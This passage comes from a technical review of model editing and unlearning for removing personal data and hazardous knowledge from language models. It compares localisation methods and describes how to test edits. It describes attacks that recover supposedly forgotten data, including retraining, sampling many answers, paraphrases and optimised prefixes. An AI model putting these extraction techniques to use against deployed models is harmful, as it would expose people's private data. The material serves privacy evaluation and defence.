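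The share of apparent personal data in the model's output that was genuine also fell, by 40% to 90%. PATCH therefore reduced real items more than invented ones. The extraction results for JEPA-PRUNE do not show this. The exception was GPT-2 Large trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. After the edit, that model leaked only about 1% of the items, but about 80% of what looked like personal data was genuine, so an attacker could trust it more.

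Hughes and colleagues compared their method with APNEAP, a successor to DEPN that also edits neurons. APNEAP kept perplexity within 1 point of the unedited models but barely reduced leakage. Since the two methods differ in both what they edit and how they choose it, the comparison can't show which difference explains the results.

### The edits compared

The results below measure different behaviours in different models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The last column lists what each study reports as a test of the selected location.

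| Method | What guided the choice | Place | Change | Main result | Location compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPAIR | Probe for the correct decision to share or refuse | 10 to 50 heads | Overwrites the output for refusals, adds a vector for disclosures | Policy error from 71.11 to 6.78 | Equally many random heads |
| PrivacyScalpel | Probe for text containing an email address | Residual stream at layer 9 | Removes or shifts autoencoder features | Leakage from 5.15% to 0.0% | Unedited autoencoders at three other layers |
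| PrivacyRestore | Probes for types of sensitive phrase | Up to 175 heads | Adds a trained, noisy vector | 24% to 94% of lost accuracy recovered | Different numbers of heads |
| DEPN, adapted | Contribution to the private token's probability | About 1% of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, all in MLPs | Sets them to zero | Names picked from 40.86% to 2.99%, model ruined | Random neurons and JEPA-PRUNE's selection |
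| JEPA-PRUNE | Contribution to the difference from a model without the private data | 1.6% of neurons, in heads and MLPs | Sets them to zero | Names extracted from 474 to 59 | One layer-matched random set |
| PATCH | Estimated effect of swapping the private item | Connections with high scores for all three types | Sets them to zero or to their average | Items extracted from 8.5% to 1.2% | The neurons chosen by APNEAP |

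## Whether locating information leads to better edits

Choosing where to edit a model by locating information in it assumes that the best place to read the information is also the best place to change it. REPAIR's results gave this assumption mixed support, since random heads achieved between 17% and 72% of the improvement. Other researchers have tested it more directly, mostly without probes, and their results conflict.

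### Information that probes read but steering did not control

A probe ranking is least useful when the probing task is too easy. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well steering controls models in realistic tasks. In one task, the model has to follow a formatting rule that the prompt doesn't mention, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The steering direction comes from 1,014 questions, each written with and without a final instruction such as "Answer in lowercase".

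A probe can tell the two versions apart just by detecting the instruction, so any head that copies something from the instruction may score 100%, whether or not it affects the format of the reply. Suppose that 640 of a model's 1,024 heads tie at 100%, with 20 in each of its 32 layers, and the engineer wants 48 of them. If the software lists tied heads in order of layer, all 48 will come from the first three layers, regardless of their effect on formatting.

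Steering was unreliable across the benchmark's tasks. All three models followed instructions better when these were in the prompt than with any steering method. Early success also did not always continue into the follow-up. In another task, an assistant has to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. One steering method made Qwen3-8B choose correctly in 42.00% of cases, compared with 40.50% for prompting, but its success rate in the follow-up was 16.25%, compared with 24.50% for prompting.

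In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between reading and steering in a 3-million-parameter model. They trained it on ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target and can backtrack after a wrong step. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75.

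Probes predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of its working. Some of this may come from the text, because by then the working often shows whether the search has succeeded. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model in three ways and counted the answers that changed on 256 new problems:

| Steering direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
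|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, at all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference in averages | 5 | 4 |
| Vector trained to make correct answers more likely | 5 | 3 |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Steering at more points in the working changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Steering the heads whose averages differed most between correct and incorrect working did not help consistently, and neither did steering random heads.

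The failure of the trained vector suggests that choosing better heads or a better direction would not fully solve the problem. The right next step differs from puzzle to puzzle, so a fixed vector may be unable to supply it. Several of the same researchers had earlier reduced sycophancy by steering selected heads, so the technique works for some behaviours.

The study's second set of labels, which mark whether the target is still within reach, may contain errors. The paper gives starting with 6 × 75 = 450 as an example of a dead end, but the player can still reach 425 by subtracting 25, which is 10 × 3 − 50 ÷ 10. The counts in the table don't depend on these labels.

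### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

The best-known challenge to the assumption dates from 2023 and concerns MLPs rather than attention heads. ROME, a method for replacing facts in a model, changes the weights of a single MLP. Its developers had chosen the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at one layer, or a few adjacent layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

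tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

For this prompt, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.5, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.54.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at layers with a large tracing effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already predicted correctly, and used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

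The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.8% figure somewhat overstates the case. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within a layer. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals. One goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it, which is closer to what a privacy engineer wants. Success varied more in these tests, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. The tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

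Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". The residual stream makes this plausible. If the MLP in layer 15 adds a vector that leads to "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 or layer 20 can add a second vector that outweighs it. Later layers receive only the sum, so an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

The experiment used short factual prompts and models no larger than 6 billion parameters. The researchers also checked rephrased prompts and facts about similar subjects, but none of their measures tests whether the original fact is still in the model and could return after further training.

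*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for unlearning, which means training a model to lose selected information. Later papers summarise its findings differently. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as showing that successful unlearning does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports that it found those parameters are not necessarily the only ones that allow effective forgetting. The second reading is weaker, because the selected parameters could still be a good choice among many.

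### Accurate localisation that did not help

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separated finding information from removing it. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B made-up facts through either the model's own weights or LoRA matrices, small trainable matrices added alongside the original weights. A score designed to detect which route was used had an AUROC of 0.981.

They then tried to remove 36 facts through each route. LoRA worked better for 35 of them, regardless of where the fact was stored. The better route was the one where the fact was stored in only 17 cases.

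If half of the facts were added by each route, 17 matches is about the number to expect. When one route works better almost every time, even perfect knowledge of where a fact is stored can't improve the choice. But the experiment compares two kinds of update rather than two places in the same network, so it provides little evidence about choosing between heads or layers.

A second experiment, closer to that choice, tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on a version of TOFU, a collection of questions about fictional authors. Qian and colleagues used each selection method to choose about six million MLP weights, less than 0.1% of the larger model. They then ran the same unlearning procedure on each selection and scored the result as the gain in forgetting minus the damage to everything else.

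The paper reports how far its method was ahead of each alternative, including choosing weights at random. Subtracting the method's lead over another alternative from its lead over random selection shows how that alternative compared with random selection. The two training objectives, NPO and SimNPO, both treat the answers to be forgotten as examples to avoid.

| How the method chooses weights | Score minus random's, NPO | Score minus random's, SimNPO |
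|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues' method | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| AP-MLP, by activation patching | −0.025 | −0.091 |
| Storage score | −0.028 | −0.155 |
| Projected Causal, by causal intervention | −0.106 | −0.125 |
| WAGLE, by attribution to individual weights | −0.132 | −0.291 |

Random selection beat seven of the nine other alternatives under both objectives, possibly because the weights most involved in answering questions about one fictional author are also necessary for answering questions about the others. The differences among the top methods are tiny, and the new method's results came from a different set of runs, so its lead over random selection may not be real.

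The new method ranks weights by the expected effect of the edit itself:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (predicted unspecific change + ε)

All three predictions come from gradients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose group A has a predicted forgetting of 0.9 and a predicted damage of 0.7, group B has 0.5 and 0.1, and both have a predicted unspecific change of 0.1. A then scores about 2 and B about 4, so changing B should give a better result even though A contributes more to forgetting.

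The best weights also depended on the training objective. For NPO and SimNPO, selecting by score produced equally large sets that shared only about a quarter of their members. With a third objective, gradient difference, Projected Causal outperformed the new method on average across four kinds of personal data. A single map of where information is stored can't explain these differences, because the information was in the same place each time.

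Locations can also become outdated as training changes the model. *Storage Is Not Strategy* cites *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which warns of this and argues for choosing locations that anticipate the changes. Qian and colleagues tried revising their selection late in training. This raised the average score by less than 0.01 in five of six sets of runs, and by 0.16 in the sixth, where scores were far larger. The revision kept the original selection unless an alternative ended with a better score, so it could not have shown a loss. These gains give little reason to think outdated locations were a serious problem here.

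### Personal data planted in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues ran the most direct test with personal data. They planted the details of fictional people in weights they had chosen, so they knew the right location before testing any method.

They continued training two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on a mixture of ordinary text and texts about 1,200 fictional people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Training on a text about one of these people could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change any weight.

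The model was supposed to forget the details of three groups of people and keep those of the other three. The target was 15% of the eligible weights. The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

Boglioni and colleagues compared four methods. AlphaEdit changes MLPs in layers 4 to 8, a choice based on earlier causal tracing. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the information to forget and the information to keep require different changes. SimNPO can change any weight. OracleGrad receives the list of target weights and can change only those.

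The localisation score is an AUROC. It is the chance that a random target weight ranks above a random other weight, by how much the method changed it or how far the change reversed the planting. The researchers tried several such measures and kept the highest score for each method. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Localisation score | Tokens still correct, addresses to forget | Tokens still correct, details to keep |
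|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the model's answers while spreading its changes almost evenly over target and other weights. It had severe side effects in the larger model, lowering MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data. OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

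The researchers then tried to recover the forgotten details by training the last two layers of each edited model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised. They asked about each of the 100 forgotten people up to 200 times and counted those whose details appeared at least once. A large share of email addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after OracleGrad.

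This order fits the idea that accurate edits last longer, but there are other explanations. AlphaEdit and MemFlex had left many more addresses in the model's answers before the attack began. SimNPO resisted the attack much better than they did, but its localisation score was barely higher, so accuracy can hardly explain the difference. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted as well as OracleGrad, although their localisation scores were as far apart as for email addresses.

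OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from SimNPO. OracleGrad's objective raises the model's error on the details to forget and lowers it on the details to keep. Adding a run that applies the same objective to a random 15% of the weights would better isolate the effect of location.

The scores of 0.500 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are weaker evidence against these methods than they appear. The target weights are scattered at random, so every module contains about the same share of them. A method that chooses whole modules can therefore score much above 0.5 only if it also favours the right weights within each module, and Boglioni and colleagues found that neither method did. For the same reason, mapping attention heads could not have located this data.

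### Planted and natural memories

Planting data at random shows what happens when somebody knows where it is. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting the details in whole heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered weights, and the models memorised about as much either way. This suggests that almost any part of a network can be made to store personal data, so the experiment can't show where ordinary training would have put it.

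Ordinary training may not concentrate the data in particular weights, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge. The models memorised more when all their weights could change, and did not reliably memorise the details when only 1% or 2% could. The researchers suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that later edits would have a known target.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) had already built separate tests for planted and natural memories. In the first, they put new information into a small set of weights and checked whether localisation methods found those weights. The second used passages that a model had memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where such passages are stored, so they switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the passage the model lost.

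According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the tests showed that localisation methods can find neurons that contribute to a memory, but that removing those neurons often affects other memorised passages. Boglioni and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that many memorised passages largely share the selected neurons.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. To stop a model from reciting any private address, an engineer could edit neurons that serve many addresses, as long as the model can still recall public ones. If only Jane Doe has asked for her address to be removed, the same edit would damage the model's memory of other people's addresses.

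### Editing where the model looks a fact up

The best evidence for localisation comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which chose layers partly with probes. The paper distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact such as which sport an athlete plays. MLPs first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Heads and MLPs in later layers then extract it and turn it into an answer in the format the prompt requires.

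Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the answer, so they tend to select parts used for extraction. Editing those parts can change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the sport in the residual stream, where the model can still retrieve it when given another kind of prompt. Guo and colleagues expected edits to the lookup stage to be more thorough.

To find this stage, they trained probes on every layer to predict which of three sports the athlete plays. They chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, not those where it was highest. Suppose the probe is right 36% of the time after layer 3, 68% after layer 4, 92% after layer 5 and 96% after layer 20. They would choose to edit the MLPs in layers 4 and 5, where accuracy rises steeply, because layer 20 may only be carrying information that earlier layers wrote.

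They fine-tuned only the selected MLPs in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained equally large sets of parameters selected by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random. They also trained all the MLPs and the whole model.

The edits used prompts of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than the other models, by over 40 percentage points.

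Each edited model was also retrained on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% in models with the lookup edits.

Probes on the edited models supported the same conclusion. Probes on early layers still identified the original sport with a peak accuracy of almost 100% after edits guided by causal tracing, but identified it much less often after lookup edits. This evidence is less independent than the other two tests because probes had also guided the choice of layers, and editing the MLPs that write the information a probe reads is likely to lower the probe's accuracy.

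The advantage did not appear in every test. Most selections did about equally well, for example, when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player. On a more varied collection of facts, the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but relearning was so difficult after every edit that it showed no difference between them. The researchers could not use probes to find the lookup stage for these facts, because the answers did not fall into a few categories. Instead, they used path patching, which replaces the signal between two chosen components, to find MLPs that act through the extraction stage.

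### Editing a small share of the weights

Das and Roy found that editing a fairly small part of a model can be enough. Their method, LOCUS, aims to remove dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge rather than personal data. It is unrelated to LocUS, which Tallini and colleagues applied to toxic language.

The method pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patches activations in both directions. A module scores highly if patching in the harmless activation lowers the model's ability to answer the hazardous question, and patching in the hazardous activation raises the model's score on the harmless one. The search goes from layers to attention and MLP blocks, then to individual weight matrices. Within the highest-scoring matrices, the method selects weights by the product of each weight and its gradient.

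In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the total causal effect, compared with 51% in a Gemma model and 47% in a Phi model. The effects are more concentrated than an even spread, but the other 80% of modules still account for about half of the total.

Das and Roy then varied how many of the selected weights the edit could change in Qwen3-8B. Before the edit, the model answered 62.1% of the hazardous questions correctly:

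| Share of weights the edit could change | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53.7% | not given |
| 1% | 41.2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |

Most of the forgetting came from the first 1% of weights, and going to 5% mainly damaged general ability. Random sets of weights of the same size might show similar diminishing returns, so this pattern alone is not evidence that the method found the right weights.

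The main results have a similar weakness. LOCUS retained 95.8% of general ability with 38.9% of hazardous answers correct, while training the whole model to forget retained 87.4% with 39.8% correct. But LOCUS also avoids directions that the model needs for other tasks, so the difference can't come from location alone. A localised edit without this protection retained 94.8% of general ability with about 43% of hazardous answers correct. A competing method that edits representations retained 94.0% at almost the same level of forgetting, a difference within the variation between runs.

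LOCUS also slowed the return of the knowledge when Das and Roy steered or retrained the edited models. They first brought all the methods to about the same level of forgetting, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in *LACUNA*. The knowledge still returned with enough steering or retraining, and Das and Roy claim only that LOCUS makes the edits more resistant, not that it deletes the knowledge permanently.

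### How both sets of results could be right

Much of the conflict disappears if the place of an edit matters but common localisation scores predict the best place poorly. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer had a large effect on success, but causal tracing did not identify the right layer for a given fact. Qian and colleagues also found large differences between selections of weights, and several informed selections did worse than random ones. An engineer may therefore learn more by trying the same edit in several places than by refining the localisation scores.

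Researchers also measured different kinds of success. An edit in almost any layer can override a fact and change the answer to a familiar prompt, so Hase and colleagues had no reason to find that editing the layer that stores the fact works better. The original fact may remain in the residual stream before the edited layer, where a new prompt format or further training can recover it. That would explain why location mattered more in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, which tested edits in both of those ways. *LACUNA* fits this account only partly, because SimNPO resisted attempts to recover phone and licence numbers even though it did not specifically change the right weights.

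The methods also locate different things. Causal tracing tests which activations restore an answer, probing tests where information can be read, and a rise in probe accuracy is used to identify the layers that make the information readable. Only the last method led to clearly more durable edits, mainly for facts about which of three sports an athlete plays.

If personal data works like those facts, a map of attention heads is seriously limited because it leaves out the MLPs, which make up the lookup stage in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. The heads with the highest scores may be the ones that carry an address from the person's name to the end of the prompt. Those heads would belong to the extraction stage, where edits were easiest to undo.

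Probes on the residual stream could help find the lookup stage, but they would need a different label from the one in PrivacyScalpel, which recorded only whether a text contained an email address. Each person's address is different, so a probe can't learn to predict it the way it can learn to predict a sport. It could instead predict something many addresses share, such as the domain, from the activation at the person's name in prompts that don't contain the address. A steep rise in accuracy would suggest which MLPs to edit. The engineer would still need to compare editing those MLPs with editing the same number of other MLPs, and with editing the highest-scoring heads, and to test each edit on the original prompts, on new prompt formats and after retraining.

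## Checking what an edit removed and what it damaged

After an edit, the engineer has to check whether the model still leaks the sensitive information, whether it still contains that information, and what else has changed. The leakage test comes first, because an edit that fails it needs no further tests.

### What zero leaks can show

With PrivacyScalpel's best settings, Frikha and colleagues saw no leaks in 13,200 prompts, but the true leakage rate may still be above zero. If each prompt leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

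p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13,200 the bound is 0.023%, or one leak in about 4,400 prompts.

The prompts were not independent, because there were four for each of 3,300 people. A model that can't produce someone's address in one template will probably fail in the other three. If the four prompts about a person always gave the same result, there would be only 3,300 separate observations, and the bound would be 0.091%, or about one in 1,100. An engineer who doesn't know how closely the four results agree should report this higher bound.

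Even that figure is too optimistic, because most of the prompts never leaked before the edit. The unedited model gave the right address for about 680 of them, which must have come from at least 170 people. The edited model leaked none of these, so the leak rate for such prompts is at most 0.44% if the prompts are independent, and at most 1.7% if they came from only 170 people.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose using a bound of this kind, called Clopper-Pearson, which also works when there are some leaks. Three leaks among 3,300 people, an observed rate of 0.09%, give an upper bound of about 0.23%. The paper applies the bound to repeated answers to a single prompt, which are independent by construction. With prompts about many people, the engineer has to decide what counts as one observation.

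A bound applies only to the kinds of prompts included in the test. The test should use people whose data was not used to choose the heads or tune the edit, but testing new people with the same four templates does not show how the edit performs on a fifth.

### Repeated sampling, new wording and other languages

Many tests have the model generate the most probable token at every step, which gives one answer per prompt. Deployed models usually sample their tokens, so less probable answers also appear. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of containing an address, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 answers contains it. *Leak@k* (2025) therefore scores the most revealing of k sampled answers.

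Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used this measure on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. After unlearning with NPO, the model revealed the forgotten fact for 18.6% of questions when it answered once, and for 75.9% when only the best of 64 answers counted. Before unlearning, the figures were 26.7% and 84.3%. Some of these correct answers are guesses. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on TOFU without the forgotten authors still answered a considerable share of the questions about them correctly. Comparison with such a model becomes more important as the number of answers allowed per question increases.

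Allowing several answers is still reasonable for personal data. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) point out in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that someone may be able to try each candidate, or harass a person at several possible addresses at once. Someone who asked for their address to be deleted would also not be satisfied if the model reliably listed it among 20 others.

Patil and colleagues used ROME to delete single facts from GPT-J, then asked the model for those facts in different words. When they allowed 20 answers per fact, they recovered 29% of the facts. Adding paraphrases to the edit's training data protected the model against those paraphrases but not new ones, so an engineer who uses paraphrases to build an edit needs different ones to test it.

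Edits also need to be tested with prompts in languages other than English. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied vectors in Llama-2's MLPs that are tied to particular concepts. In the unedited model, the average activation of these vectors was 2.50 for ordinary English questions but 1.51 for questions in a language with little training data. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model may partly use other vectors for the same topic in other languages. If so, an edit located with English prompts could miss those vectors.

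A check for leaks can also miss a rephrased secret. For example, a search for the exact string "jane.doe@example.com" misses "jane dot doe at example dot com". *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the term "spurious unlearning" for cases where a metric indicates success although the model has only rephrased the secret. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same title as Reisizadeh and colleagues' study, found that tests often overestimate unlearning when they ignore related facts that the model retains. If the model no longer recites Jane Doe's email address but still gives her employer and the pattern of its addresses, the deletion has achieved little because a user may be able to work hers out.

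### Why the original probe cannot judge the edit

Rerunning the original probe is a weak test of an edit, because the edit targeted that probe's direction. If the edit projects out that direction, the probe can do no better than chance. With LEACE, even a retrained linear probe must fail on the data used to fit the eraser.

A steering vector can make the old probe miss memorised information without removing that information. Suppose the probe's score, before the sigmoid, is 2 for a prompt about a memorised address and −2 for a prompt about an unknown one. Steering subtracts the same vector from both activations and lowers both scores by 6, to −4 and −8. The old probe now gives probabilities of 2% and 0.03%, as if the model had memorised neither address. But the scores still differ by 4, so a new probe with the same weights and an offset 6 higher separates the two prompts as well as the old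 probe did before steering.

Overwriting a head's output with a fixed average removes all information about the particular prompt from that output, so any probe there must fail. Other heads may still carry the same information to later layers.

The engineer should train fresh probes on the edited model's activations, using prompts whose people and templates played no part in the edit. These probes should cover the edited location and the residual stream at every later layer, because later layers can rebuild information that the edit erased. They should include small nonlinear probes as well as linear ones, because the model's MLPs are nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe misses.

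### Deleted facts that stayed readable

Patil and colleagues gave an early warning about what can remain inside. They edited GPT-J to give an empty reply instead of a fact, then converted the activations of its intermediate layers into lists of likely words. With ROME, on one collection of facts, the "deleted" answer was among 20 candidates for up to 38% of the facts. With MEMIT, a relative of ROME that edits several MLPs, it was among them for 89% of the facts in another collection. Patil and colleagues also built edits that changed the intermediate layers, and tested all the edits with two ways of reading those layers. These are the results for ROME on the first collection:

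| Aim of the edit | Facts found by first method | Facts found by second method | Facts found by rewording the question | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an empty reply | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| Hide the answer from the first method | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 points |
| Make the intermediate word lists uninformative | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |

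The edit in the second row looks successful by the first method, but the second method, which was not used to build that edit, still found a fifth of the facts. The third edit did well against both methods, but rewording the question recovered as many facts as before.

The percentages may include some lucky guesses. The answers were single tokens, such as the name of a country, and a list of 20 likely candidates will sometimes contain the right country even if the model never knew the fact. The main experiments don't include a comparison with a model that never knew the facts. When only one candidate was allowed, it was right 18% of the time, which is harder to explain by luck.

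Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful fresh probe, a decoder for each layer that turns the layer's activations directly into text. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the other 20%. On a collection of news articles, all the unlearning methods had brought verbatim copying close to zero, yet the decoders recovered a significant part of the text from several layers. For example, one model answered a question about the year of a party with "2004", while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct "2005".

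How well RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, appeared to work depended on the type of probe. RMU had done well in earlier tests with linear probes, which only had to pick an answer from a list. When the probe had to write the answer out, RMU leaked more than two other methods did, although those methods had scored worse on multiple-choice questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how the last activation, h, can contain an answer that doesn't affect the output. The model computes its logits as Wh + b and converts them to probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. If moving h along some direction v changes three logits from (2, 1, 0) to (5, 4, 3), the probabilities stay the same. A probe can then read information along v that is invisible in the output. They prove that, under some assumptions about noise, h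 can contain a large amount of hidden information while the output reveals none. The theorem doesn't prove that unlearning methods produce this in practice.

Image classifiers made to forget a whole class give similar results. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), two methods reduced a network's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but newly trained linear probes recognised it with 70% and 75% accuracy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also recovered forgotten classes with new linear probes. These scores are hard to interpret alone, because features a network learns from nine kinds of object often distinguish a tenth it has never seen.

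### A model that never saw the data

The comparison with a model that never trained on the data is important because a fresh probe can learn information that isn't in the edited model. Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU test covers 400 questions about 20 authors. Unless they kept all the questions about each author on the same side of the split, the probe was trained on answers about the same authors it was later tested on. Their "original" model, trained on everything, shows how much the probe can recover before unlearning, but not how much it would recover from a model that never trained on the data.

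Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers and should have been unable to predict them. TOFU evidently contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. When a test trains a probe, or the model itself, on part of such a dataset, knowledge gained from that training can be mistaken for knowledge the model already had.

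An optimised prompt can also supply information. Feng and colleagues examined a test in which a 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on roughly 1,300 multiple-choice questions. Encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The prefix could therefore have contained the answers, though this calculation doesn't prove that it did. They also optimised a prefix on a model that had been overfitted to the questions, and that prefix raised the accuracy of a different, untouched model from 39.9% to 53.8%.

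The same problem affects *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It put the original network's features for a class back into the unlearned network. If the network then recognized the class again, the paper treated this as a sign that the class had only been suppressed. But those features came from the original network, so the test shows that the later layers can still use them, not that the unlearned network can still produce them.

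An engineer should run every fresh probe on three models: the unedited one, the edited one and one that never trained on the data. If the AUROCs are 0.93, 0.79 and 0.78, the edited model is close to one that never had the information. If the edited model still scores 0.79 but the model that never trained on the data scores 0.55, much of the information is probably still there.

For a model fine-tuned on private records, the engineer can produce the third model by repeating the fine-tuning without the records in question. Repeating pretraining is usually too expensive, and the best substitute is a group of similar people whose records were randomly withheld from training. Without the third model or such a group, the engineer can report that a probe still detects some information, but not how much of it the model memorized.

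### Whether the information comes back

Retraining can reveal information that probes miss. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment on the unlearning method RMU in which a model correctly answered 64.4% of questions about hazardous biology before unlearning and 29.9% afterward. Training the unlearned model on only five examples of text it was supposed to keep raised its score to 62.4%.

Training data from an unrelated subject is less likely to supply the answers. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small course project, training on school mathematics raised an RMU model's biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the 73.2% it had scored before unlearning. Its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell slightly, so general improvement can't explain the recovery. For a model unlearned with gradient difference, the biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but MMLU also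 rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged that model's general ability, and the training seems to have repaired it.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why a model's behaviour may not reflect the information it holds internally. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but could still process them correctly when they appeared in a prompt. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

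The number of steps until the output changes grows as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number until the internal representation decays grows as 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay to random drift in the weights. They saw a similar gap between the two changes in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one, though neither experiment involved personal data. If the pattern holds for personal data, an unlearning run that stops as soon as the leaks stop will usually be too short to remove the internal representation behind them.

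### Traces in the weights

Hong and colleagues examined the weights directly. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ_j m_j v_j

The vectors v_j are part of the model's weights, and the coefficients m_j depend on the prompt. Multiplying v_j by the matrix that produces the logits shows which words it promotes. For one vector, the top words include "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". Hong and colleagues found 375 such concept vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They kept the 285 where adding noise to the vector changed the model's answers about the concept much more than its answers about other concepts.

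They then unlearned each concept with existing methods and compared each vector's top 200 words before and after. The first score in this table is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. The other two measure how closely the model's answers overlap with its old ones, where 1 means no change. All the results are for Llama-2:

| Method | Top words kept | Overlap with old answers, same concept | Overlap with old answers, other concepts |
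|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle, which destroys the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

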